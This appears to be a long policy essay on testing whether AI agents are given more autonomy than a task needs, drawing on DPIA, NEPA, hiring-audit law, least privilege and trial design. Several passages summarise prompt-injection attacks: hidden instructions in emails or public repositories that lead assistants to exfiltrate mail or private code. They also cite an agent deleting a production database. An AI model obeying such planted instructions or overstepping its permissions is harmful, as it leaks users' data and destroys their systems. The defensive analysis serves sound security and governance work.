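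The Spanish cases also mostly involve biometrics. In February 2023 the AEPD fined GSMA, organiser of the Mobile World Congress trade show, 200,000 euros under Article 35. Another fine, of 365,000 euros, concerned biometric time clocks at work, and ECIJA's *Resolución sancionadora de la AEPD por uso de datos biométricos* (2024) lists an insufficient DPIA as one of three breaches. Spain's football league has contested a fine of one million euros over stadium biometrics. According to Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics*, the league argues that it did not have to carry out a DPIA because it processes no data itself.

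Necessity is easier to judge for biometric systems than it would be for most AI agents. People proved their identity with cards and documents long before software could recognise faces, so a regulator can point to an alternative that already works at a known speed. If an office whose email agent has replaced part of its staff says that approving every reply would take too long, a regulator can object that the office has not tested this, but may have no working example of approval to point to.

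## How is a duty to consider alternatives evaded in other fields?

The GDPR has required DPIAs only since 2018, whereas US federal agencies have had to study alternatives to their projects since 1970, and opponents regularly sue them over this duty. New York City's law on hiring software and Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms are much newer than the US duty. Neither centres on comparing alternatives, but both let organisations assess themselves. A deployer could avoid a gate on autonomy in the same ways that organisations avoid these rules.

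### One reservoir for two water systems

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it builds or permits a project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement compares the project with reasonable alternatives. NEPA regulates only how the agency decides, so the agency may still choose the most harmful option, whereas a proportionality test can rule that option out.

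An alternative counts as reasonable only if it serves the project's purpose, so an agency that defines the purpose narrowly has fewer alternatives to study. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered such a purpose in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997).

The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted more water, and so did a neighbouring rural water district with 15,000 customers. In 1989 Marion asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dam Sugar Creek and supply both from the new lake, which would flood about 1.5 square miles of wetlands, woods and farmland. The Corps decided that the project would have no significant effect on the environment and did not need a full environmental impact statement. A judge disagreed and cancelled the permit, noting that there was no evidence that only Marion could supply the district. The Corps then wrote the statement,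 but considered only single sources that could supply both customers, and reissued the permit in 1996.

The appeals court ordered the permit cancelled again. It found that the general goal was to get more water to Marion and the district, and that the Corps had never studied whether using one source was the best way to do that. Landowners had suggested that Marion connect its treatment plant to an existing pipeline from another lake. The pipeline was seven miles from the plant, while Sugar Creek was twelve. Because the Corps had assumed a single source, it never considered using this pipeline in a plan with separate supplies.

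The Corps argued that Marion, as the project's builder, could define its purpose. The judges answered that an agency must compare ways of reaching the general goal and treat self-serving statements from a project's main beneficiary with some scepticism. Marion also said that two projects would cost more than one, but gave no figures.

The judges accepted that a single source was perhaps, even probably, the right answer. Like the EU judges in the farm subsidy case, they objected that officials had left reasonable alternatives unexamined. They also limited the duty to alternatives that might be workable, because every comparison takes time and money.

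An office could copy Marion by deciding that one agent must handle all its correspondence, from questions about opening hours to refunds. It would then never consider having an agent answer simple questions on its own while staff decide refunds. The judges' answer to Marion applies here too, because the office's general goal is to reply promptly and correctly. It would need evidence that a single agent with a single grant of autonomy is the only good way to do that.

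A project's purpose can legitimately rule out alternatives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* defends highway officials who dropped all designs with only ten lanes because these would not relieve current and future congestion. Opponents can test that claim against traffic forecasts. By contrast, a requirement that there be only one water source excludes using two by definition, however well they would work.

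US courts disagree about how much freedom applicants should have to define a project's purpose. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had taken the opposite view in 1991. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Hoosier Environmental Council v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2013) summarises a later Seventh Circuit case, under a different statute, about a highway across Indiana wetlands. The court held that the Corps could not simply rubber-stamp another agency's assurances, but could rely on the federal highway agency's detailed analysis. A deployer might similarly want to rely on its supplier's analysis, but the supplier profits from the sale, so its claims warrant the scepticism that the court demanded in *Simmons*.

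### Deference after Seven County

In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, the US Supreme Court made environmental reviews much harder to challenge. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), all eight participating justices agreed that the agency that approved the railway did not have to consider the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) notes that five justices joined the majority opinion, which sums up the judge's role in cases under the National Environmental Policy Act in one word, "Deference".

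The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) told judges not to micromanage how an agency examines effects and feasible alternatives, so long as its choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even when an environmental impact statement is deficient, a court does not always have to cancel the project's approval.

The justices did not decide how narrowly an agency may word a purpose, so they did not directly overrule *Simmons*, but it is weaker. An agency can now argue that its choice of purpose deserves the same deference as its choice of alternatives, and its permit might stand even if it loses that argument. Crowell & Moring adds that the *Simmons* judges had relied on the White House's NEPA regulations as well as on the Act, and the White House had recently rescinded those regulations.

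Critics of the older case law welcomed the change. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. Marion still had no new water supply eight years after its application, which gives this complaint some support. But the judges blamed officials who had refused to consider obvious alternatives even after a court told them to.

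Delay is a weaker objection to a gate on an agent's autonomy than to one on a reservoir, because an office can try having the agent draft replies for staff to approve, while nobody can build a reservoir on a trial basis. The Supreme Court's approach to remedies would be a bigger problem, because it could let a deployer keep running its agent as proposed after failing the test.

### An audit law that most employers met with silence

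Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the "impact ratio" is calculated. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a poor result and keeping the tool.

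The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways this can happen: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. For example, the law covers software whose score counts for 40 percent of a decision when an interview and a written test count for 30 percent each. Outsiders cannot see these weights, yet swapping those of the score and the interview would take the same software outside the law, unless the score can also overrule the other results.

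For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the study found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices, but only 11 with both.

The researchers could not tell from these numbers how many employers had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might use one but have decided that the law didn't cover it, might have hidden the audit deep in its website, or might never have heard of the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

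Employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish their audits, because people suing for discrimination could use a published audit as evidence. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for non-compliance, and a discrimination case can cost far more. They report that several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair, but the interviewed auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold.

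By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 percent of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. The gap is hard to interpret because much of that software may fall outside the law. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

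A deployer could evade a gate on agents in the same way. If the gate applied only to agents that act without approval, an office could have a staff member click "approve" on every reply, declare that its agent merely assists, and file nothing. Outsiders would not know whether the staff member reads the replies, or even whether the office has an agent.

A better-designed duty could remove this ambiguity by requiring every organisation that uses an agent to file a short, dated statement in a public register. The statement would describe what the agent may do and, if the organisation thinks the gate does not apply, explain why. Organisations could still lie or hide an agent, but they could no longer claim an exemption by saying nothing. New York City has no central register of audits and leaves each employer to post its own.

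### What the city's inspectors checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that found the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

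Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies in the sample came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The inspectors therefore left out employers that had published nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find the rest. But applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and those who suspected it had trouble reaching the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

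The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it had hardly looked for any. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer reviews of bias audits and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about and to research why complaints were so rare.

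The department has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The extra staff will do little to reduce null compliance if they keep checking employers that have already published. A separate state audit, covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city government similarly relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

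An agent's deployer could benefit from the same blind spot. If regulators read only the assessments that organisations send them, a careful deployer attracts scrutiny that it could have avoided by sending nothing. Regulators could also follow leads from other agencies and ask for demonstrations of the tools, as the Comptroller's recommendations suggest. An inspector could also pick organisations at random and ask to see what permissions their agents hold.

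### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that gives points for features that raise risk, such as effects that are hard to reverse. The system's score, as a share of the maximum, places it at one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

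Departments can lower a system's risk score by taking precautions. If the system earns at least 80 percent of the points available for mitigation, the department deducts 15 percent from the score. A system that scores 55 percent would then fall below 50 percent, from level III to level II, and no longer need a person to make the final decision. Some of the mitigation points are for having documented procedures, for example to test data for bias, so a department may gain autonomy for its system partly by writing a procedure, whether or not the procedure works well.

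The score works as a risk threshold, so it does not show whether the task requires that much autonomy. However, recent versions of the questionnaire include a question about whether the department considered alternatives without automation.

There is some evidence of missing assessments. In 2021 *The Globe and Mail* reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI tools in recruiting executives without completing an assessment. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in the federal government. Departments had published assessments for only a small fraction of them, but many may not need one, so the gap is as hard to interpret as New York's. There is even less evidence that departments deliberately score systems too low. Departments publish their answers, but outsiders usually lack the internal records needed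 to check them.

An office could understate its agent's risks on such a questionnaire as easily as in a DPIA. Canada's main safeguards are publication and expert review, but review is compulsory only from level II upwards. An office that scores its agent at level I therefore avoids the reviewer, much as one that reports a low risk in a DPIA avoids the regulator. Basing each answer on a record would be a firmer safeguard. For example, the office could count how many refunds it wrongly refused and how many of those customers eventually got their money.

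### When procedures count as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman theorized that such procedures can replace the result a law was meant to achieve. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, employers were unsure how to comply. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers spread these measures as good practice. Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence that an employer had acted fairly, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman calls this symbolic compliance and argues in *Working Law* (2016) that employers in effect helped write the law that governed them.

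The theory has some quantitative support. In a 2011 study of about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2019). Companies appoint privacy officers, train staff, buy compliance software and fill in impact assessments, and regulators may accept all this as protection even if the products still collect as much data as before. This can happen without bad faith, because a compliance officer who must show that the company met a duty will naturally prefer a task that produces a document.

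From October 2027, a new Connecticut law will require employers to tell applicants and employees about automated tools, but it will not require a bias audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). In discrimination cases, courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing. That could reward employers that found and fixed a problem, but it could also protect those that merely commissioned a test, if judges do not read the results.

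The office could set up an AI oversight committee, write a policy on human review and log every approval. A regulator who only checks that these exist would learn little about whether the agent has more autonomy than necessary. The regulator would learn more from how many proposals the committee has narrowed or refused, and how often staff change a reply before approving it. Low numbers could mean that the proposals and replies were good, so the regulator would still need to examine a sample of them.

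### Can paperwork change a design?

Organisations tend to comply symbolically with paper duties, but some of these duties do change what they build or buy. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the city's law on them. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) also describes employers avoiding the tools, despite the lack of enforcement. The prospect of an audit deterred them even though the law did not forbid them to use a biased tool. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require an audit of the people who make the decisions instead.

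Research on workplace diversity provides stronger evidence. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private US workplaces over about three decades. Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity, through dedicated staff or a task force, later promoted more women and Black employees into management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did much less. Employers could cite any of these measures as evidence of good intentions, so a court that treated them all as equal would have overlooked the difference in their results.

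Something similar seems to be true of privacy assessments. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two US departments that were adopting radio chips for border and travel documents under the same duty to assess privacy. The Department of Homeland Security took the assessment much more seriously than the State Department. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference largely to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expertise and standing inside the department. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a DPIA by the office deploying the agent is more likely to narrow the agent's permissions if a data protection officer who understands the software can object before anyone signs the contract.

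## What is the least autonomy that will do the job?

A data protection officer who wants an agent to have less autonomy has to know which designs give it less. An agent that may read one mailbox clearly has less autonomy than one that may also read ten others. It is harder to compare an agent that may read everything but send nothing with one that may read little but send anything. Computer security has had a rule for limiting what programs can do since the 1970s, and several recent works extend it to agents.

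### Least privilege

Security engineers use a rule called *least privilege*, which says that programs and users should have only the permissions they need to do their job. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. For example, a program that prints sales reports should be able to read the sales figures but not change them, so that an attacker who takes over the program can't use it to change them either.

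Least privilege resembles the necessity step because both reject anything beyond what the purpose requires. But least privilege assumes that a program either can or cannot do its job. An agent with less data may still do its job, only a little worse or more slowly, and least privilege doesn't specify how much worse is acceptable. The necessity step does, by counting only alternatives that achieve the aim about as well.

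Organisations find it hard to follow even the simple rule of granting only the permissions a task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. They also cite a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Unused permissions often go unnoticed because the people who hold them never need them. An agent may use them if an attacker hides an instruction in something it reads.

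Deployers can apply the rule to agents in finer detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would limit which tools an agent can see, when it may use each one, what it may do with it, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. The office could let its agent send email only to the person who wrote in, so that nobody could trick it into forwarding files to another address. But an attacker could still write in and ask for somebody else's file in the reply. To prevent that, the office would have to consider what the agent can read together with where it can send email.

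### Permissions that combine

Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an organisation an email containing a hidden instruction. When someone later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it follows the instruction and sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. There are good reasons to let an email assistant both read and send mail, so a reviewer who looked at each permission separately could reasonably approve both.

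Permissions can also combine across agents. Parisel points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access to it. Someone who checked only which data the first agent can open would consider that agent harmless.

Companies commonly forbid employees to approve payments they requested themselves, and security researchers have long studied such *separation of duty* rules. The rules work well when somebody can list the dangerous combinations of permissions in advance. Listing them is harder for an agent that chooses its own sequence of steps, because even ten permissions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

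### Least agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three causes of the problem. A tool may have functions the agent doesn't need, the tool may have too many permissions on other systems, or the agent may take high-impact actions without anyone's approval.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The developer has chosen a plugin that can also send messages, so a malicious email can make the assistant forward private information. The developer could prevent this by using a plugin that only reads mail, by giving the assistant a read-only login, or by having the user press "send" on every message.

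OWASP announced a separate list of risks for agents in December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The list introduced the principle of *least agency*, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting agents only the autonomy they require. This goes further than least privilege, because an agent with the right permissions may still have too much freedom in how it uses them.

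The principle rests on expert judgment and on incidents showing that autonomous agents can do serious damage, such as one in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database. OWASP did not test whether agents with less autonomy would have done the same work equally well, which a deployer needs to know at the necessity step. Concern has grown, with excessive agency rising from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications to third in the 2026 revision, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

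### A mathematical version

Parisel's theory of least autonomy tries to measure how far an agent's authority reaches. An organisation first draws its systems as a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, departments below it and individual files or tools at the bottom. The distance between two different resources is

*d* = *m* / 2^(2*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. The multiplier *m* ranges from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. Suppose the office's complaints file has a multiplier of 1.75. Its distance from an equally sensitive file in the same department, at depth 1, is 1.75/8, or about 0.22, and its distance from one in another department is 1.75/2, or about 0.88.

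A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent can act on two resources that are further apart than a set limit, counting what it can reach through other agents it influences.
- The organisation has explicitly allowed every significant influence of one agent on another.
- No agents can combine their authority in a forbidden way, for example when one agent steers another that approves its access.

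Parisel proves that two resources are never further apart than the larger of their distances to any third. Parisel also proves that an organisation that starts counting weaker influences between agents will still find every forbidden combination it had already found. In an invented company with ten agents, two pairs form forbidden combinations even though each agent stays within the individual limit. In one pair, an agent trying to get something released writes the evidence that the other reads before approving the release. The example shows that the method can find combinations that checking each agent separately would miss, but Parisel has not tested it on a real company.

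The theory works as a risk threshold. Despite its name, it does not identify the least autonomy a task needs, because none of its conditions refers to the task. An agent that needs one file can meet them all with access to twenty, so a deployer would still have to look for a narrower design that does the job.

The distance can also mislead. It is zero between reading a file and deleting it, a limitation Parisel acknowledges. The office's complaints file and its outgoing mail might both belong to customer service, which would put them about 0.22 apart, well within the limit of 0.5 in Parisel's example. Yet an agent with access to just those two could leak the complaints. The office could move outgoing mail to a separate branch of the tree, but only if someone had already noticed the danger. The theory's most useful lesson for a deployer is to count what an agent can reach through other agents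 as part of its grant.

### Levels of autonomy

A simpler approach is to rank agents on a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The car industry has a similar scale for automated driving. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five user roles that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

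Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with one agent that has the same model and tools throughout. A user asks it about the economic impact of generative AI.

| User's role | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for comments |
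| Approver | Works alone unless it needs something such as a password or a confirmation |
| Observer | Delivers a finished report without asking anything |

The scale works well here because only the user's role changes, but it works badly when the agents also differ in what they can do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but asks for feedback. The calculator agent is more autonomous, although it can do very little harm. A necessity test based only on these levels could reject it in favour of the agent with many tools.

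The names of the levels can also cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* compares Feng's scale with one by Morris and colleagues, which, unlike Feng's, names its levels after the AI's role. On Morris's scale, "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3, while Feng's scale reverses them. A contract for a "consultant" agent would have to specify whether the user consults the agent or the agent consults the user.

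*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's level of autonomy from its permissions and spending limits. The five autonomy levels, A0 to A4, range from only observing to acting alone and delegating authority to other agents. An agent at A2 needs approval for any consequential action, while an agent at A3 acts alone within set limits.

Feng and colleagues also suggest a test for assigning a level. The tester first runs the agent without help. If the agent misses a target success rate, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. This finds the *most* autonomous design that reaches the target. A necessity test would have to start with the most user involvement and reduce it only as far as needed to reach the target. If an agent reached the target at all five levels, Feng's test would classify the user as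 an observer, while a necessity test would favour making the user an operator.

### Comparing grants part by part

To compare agents that differ in several ways, a deployer can write each grant of autonomy as a list of five components:

- the data the agent may read
- the actions it may take
- the point at which a person reviews each action
- how long the grant lasts
- how much the agent may spend

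Each component of autonomy has its own order from narrow to wide. A set of files is narrower than any larger set that contains it. Approval before an action is narrower than a check afterwards, which is narrower than no review. Shorter periods and lower spending limits are also narrower.

One grant is *less autonomous* than another if none of its components is wider and at least one is narrower. This is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of grants but not others. It doesn't require weighing components against each other, such as deciding how many files are worth one approval.

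The necessity step also considers effectiveness. Let *E*(*g*) be how well the agent achieves the aim under grant *g*, and let *t* be the target. The deployer keeps only the grants for which *E*(*g*) is at least *t*. Among these, a grant is *minimal* if no other is less autonomous. A proposal that reaches the target but is not minimal fails the necessity step, because a less autonomous grant would also reach the target. On a strict reading of the German test, *t* is the proposal's own effectiveness. Under the Canadian test, *t* would be slightly lower.

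The deployer should record the point of review separately for each action, and treat a forbidden action as less autonomous than one that needs approval. In OWASP's email example, an assistant that summarises mail but cannot send it is less autonomous than one that can send after approval. If the deployer recorded only "no review" for the first assistant and "approval" for the second, the first would look more autonomous on that component. Separate entries rank the read-only assistant lower. Summarising mail doesn't require sending it, so the version that sends after approval fails the necessity step.

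The entries also have to match what happens in practice, because people may approve requests without reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests, although most of those requests may have been reasonable.

### Several minimal grants

Suppose the office wants to answer 95 percent of emails correctly within two working days. It considers five designs, each of which would run for a year without letting the agent spend money. The results in this table are made up.

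| Design | Customer files the agent may read | Sending replies | Reaches the target? | Minimal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | All | Without approval | Yes | No |
| Supervised | All | After approval | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted | Only the writer's own | Without approval | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted and supervised | Only the writer's own | After approval | No | – |
| No agent | None | Staff write every reply | No | – |

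The supervised agent can attach records of similar cases to its drafts, so staff can check the drafts quickly. The restricted agent's drafts are usually right, but it can't attach those records. If staff had to approve its drafts too, they would spend so long looking up similar cases that the backlog would return.

The necessity step rules out the broad design, because the supervised and restricted designs are both less autonomous and still reach the target. It does not settle which of those two to use, since the supervised agent reads more and the restricted agent acts with less review. A customer concerned about privacy may prefer the restricted agent, while someone waiting for a decision on a complaint may prefer the supervised one. The office has to choose between them at the balancing step.

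Such ties could be common. If each of the five components were equally likely to favour either of two designs, one design would be narrower on all five only one time in 16. Assessors can reduce ties by starting from the proposal and narrowing one component at a time, so that each new design is less autonomous than the one it came from. They may still find several minimal grants, but they will have compared the proposal with designs that could show it grants more autonomy than the job needs.

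A deployer might also try to create a tie. If the office shortened the broad design from twelve months to eleven, both minimal grants would last longer than it and could no longer count against it. The obvious answer is to shorten the minimal grants to eleven months too, which should hardly affect how well they work.

A more serious difficulty is that the order measures the agent's autonomy, while the legal test concerns the intrusion on people. Reducing autonomy can increase intrusion, because staff who approve replies also read them. If the office added staff access to the list as a sixth component, requiring approval would make a design narrower on review but wider on staff access, so the necessity step could never prefer that design when staff would not otherwise read the email. It seems better to keep the five components, note any intrusion that an alternative adds, and reject the alternative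 at the necessity step only if the added intrusion is plainly worse than the autonomy removed. Less clear cases belong at the balancing step.

### No agent at all

The office has to consider using no agent, because that option grants the least autonomy. If the aim is to answer 95 percent of emails correctly within two days and staff can already do that, even an agent that only drafts replies is unnecessary.

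The simple program that could answer questions about opening hours is another candidate. Like the restricted agent, it acts without approval, but its actions are much narrower because it can send only a few standard texts, while the agent can write anything.

Removing the agent reduces its autonomy to zero but does not necessarily make the arrangement less intrusive. Staff then read all the correspondence, and the people who wrote in may wait longer for help they need.

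### When the task changes

A necessity test before deployment works best when the agent will keep doing the same task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose tasks vary. With a common type of GitHub access token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (a store of project files) that its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

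Researchers have shown how an attacker could exploit permissions that an agent doesn't need for its task. In their demonstration, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But that token would be too limited if the user next asked the agent to fix faulty code, which requires write permission, or to work in another repository.

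A fixed set of permissions has to cover all of an agent's tasks, so it is too broad for most of them. If the user narrows it, the agent has to keep asking for more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's permissions change with its current task, and that deployers decide when it needs new authorisation.

Working out what each task requires is still an unsolved problem, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Limiting an agent to those requirements is also harder when it operates a computer or browser than when its tools have clear definitions. Software can derive the permissions from the user's request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated request may lead it to grant more than the user intended.

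Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily gain more, within an outer limit set by its owner. Each extra permission expires. In their example, read permissions last at most 60 minutes and write permissions at most 20. Extra permissions also use up a budget that refills over time. A permission uses more of the budget if it is powerful, if the agent has made many recent requests, or if it brings the agent closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use, so it can choose a way to do the task that uses less and return permissions early.

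The system always forbids some combinations of features. One is similar to the combination that the AEPD's rule of 2 excludes, but its third feature is the ability to send information out or change things. The system records what the agent has had access to during a session, because the agent may still have a private file's contents in its working memory after giving up access to the file.

In a simulation, the agent fixes faulty code by first requesting permission to read it, then requesting permission to write only after finding the problem. It holds the write permission for 6 minutes and uses 93 units of its budget. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. In a simulated attack, the agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the system blocks its attempts to publish their contents.

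Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it on real agents. They show that, under certain assumptions, the agent can never hold a forbidden combination or exceed the limits on its extra authority, however it behaves. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can act only through permissions the system controls, which would be false if one of its tools contained a saved password. It is also uncertain whether agents would respond to the costs. In a 544-scenario study they cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases.

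Even brief access can be dangerous, because an agent can leak a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either forbidding actions whose misuse nobody can undo or requiring approval for each one.

Duration determines where an elastic grant ranks among other grants. If it has the same outer limit as a fixed grant but gives the agent each permission only briefly, it allows less autonomy. If the agent can also do the work about as well under the elastic grant, the fixed grant fails the necessity step.

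The outer limit on the permissions an agent can borrow needs its own justification. Germany's constitutional court judged police data analysis by everything the law permitted, and applying the same approach to an agent would mean counting every permission it could borrow. In the simulation, the agent may borrow permission to change any of 50 repositories, although its legitimate tasks require changes to only one. The owner would have to justify including the other 49.

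## How can anyone show that a less autonomous design would not work as well?

An office that rejects staff approval as too slow can test that prediction by giving the same kind of work to a design that requires approval and one that doesn't, then measuring how much worse the first does. Medical researchers use such comparisons, called non-inferiority trials, to find out whether a new treatment works about as well as an existing one.

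### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the office proposes an agent that sends replies without approval. The alternative is the same agent with the same access, except that a staff member approves each reply. The office assigns incoming emails to the two designs at random, so that neither gets the easier ones. Everything else has to stay the same, because if one design also had a newer model, nobody could tell whether the model or the approval step caused a difference in results.

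The office then needs one measure of success, such as whether the person received a correct reply within two working days. A reply still waiting for approval on the third day counts as a failure. Whoever grades the replies should not know which design produced them. The office must also choose the measure before it sees any results. If it tried five unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing that approval does worse, it would have a 23 percent chance of getting at least one such false result.

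Finally, the office sets a margin, which is the largest shortfall it will still count as equally effective. If the margin is 3 percentage points and the unsupervised agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, the design with approval counts as equally effective if it succeeds more than 87 percent of the time. No trial can prove that two designs perform identically, so the looser Canadian standard is easier to test than a strict reading of the German one.

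A sensible margin depends on what the office already tolerates. If its success rate fell by 3 points during last summer's holidays and nobody acted, it can hardly call a 3-point loss unacceptable now. It has to write the margin down before it sees the results. Otherwise it could see a 2-point shortfall and then decide that only 1 point was acceptable.

### How many emails does it take?

If both designs really succeed at the same rate *p*, the number of emails needed for each design is about

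*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *m* is the margin. With 1.645, the chance of accepting approval when it is a full margin worse is at most 5 percent. With 0.842, the trial has an 80 percent chance (its "power") of showing that approval is good enough when the designs are equal. For a success rate of 90 percent and a margin of 3 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0009, or about 1,240 emails for each design.

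| Margin | Emails per design | Length of trial at 300 emails a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 445 | 3 working days |
| 3 points | 1,240 | 8 working days |
| 1 point | 11,100 | 74 working days |

The office needs fewer emails if it tests both designs on the same ones. The agent drafts a reply, the office saves a copy of what the agent would have sent, and a staff member then edits or approves the draft. If exactly one of the two versions is correct for 6 percent of emails, and each version is the correct one in half of those cases, testing for a 3-point margin requires about 410 emails in total.

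This shortcut works for correctness but not for delay, because staff who can quickly approve 20 emails a day may fall far behind at 300. To measure delay, the office has to have staff approve the full load. It could alternate weeks with and without approval, but all the emails in a week share the same backlog, so 1,500 emails from one week provide much less evidence about delay than 1,500 spread over a year.

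### The null hypothesis assigns the burden of proof

A statistical test starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and keeps it unless the results strongly contradict it. The calculation above assumes that approval is at least 3 points worse, so anyone who favours approval has to disprove that. The office could instead assume that approval is less than 3 points worse, and would then have to disprove this before letting the agent send replies alone.

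Suppose it tries each design on 100 emails, and both get 90 right. Approval could still plausibly be anywhere from 7 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial disproves neither assumption. With the same results, the unsupervised agent passes the necessity step under the first assumption and fails it under the second.

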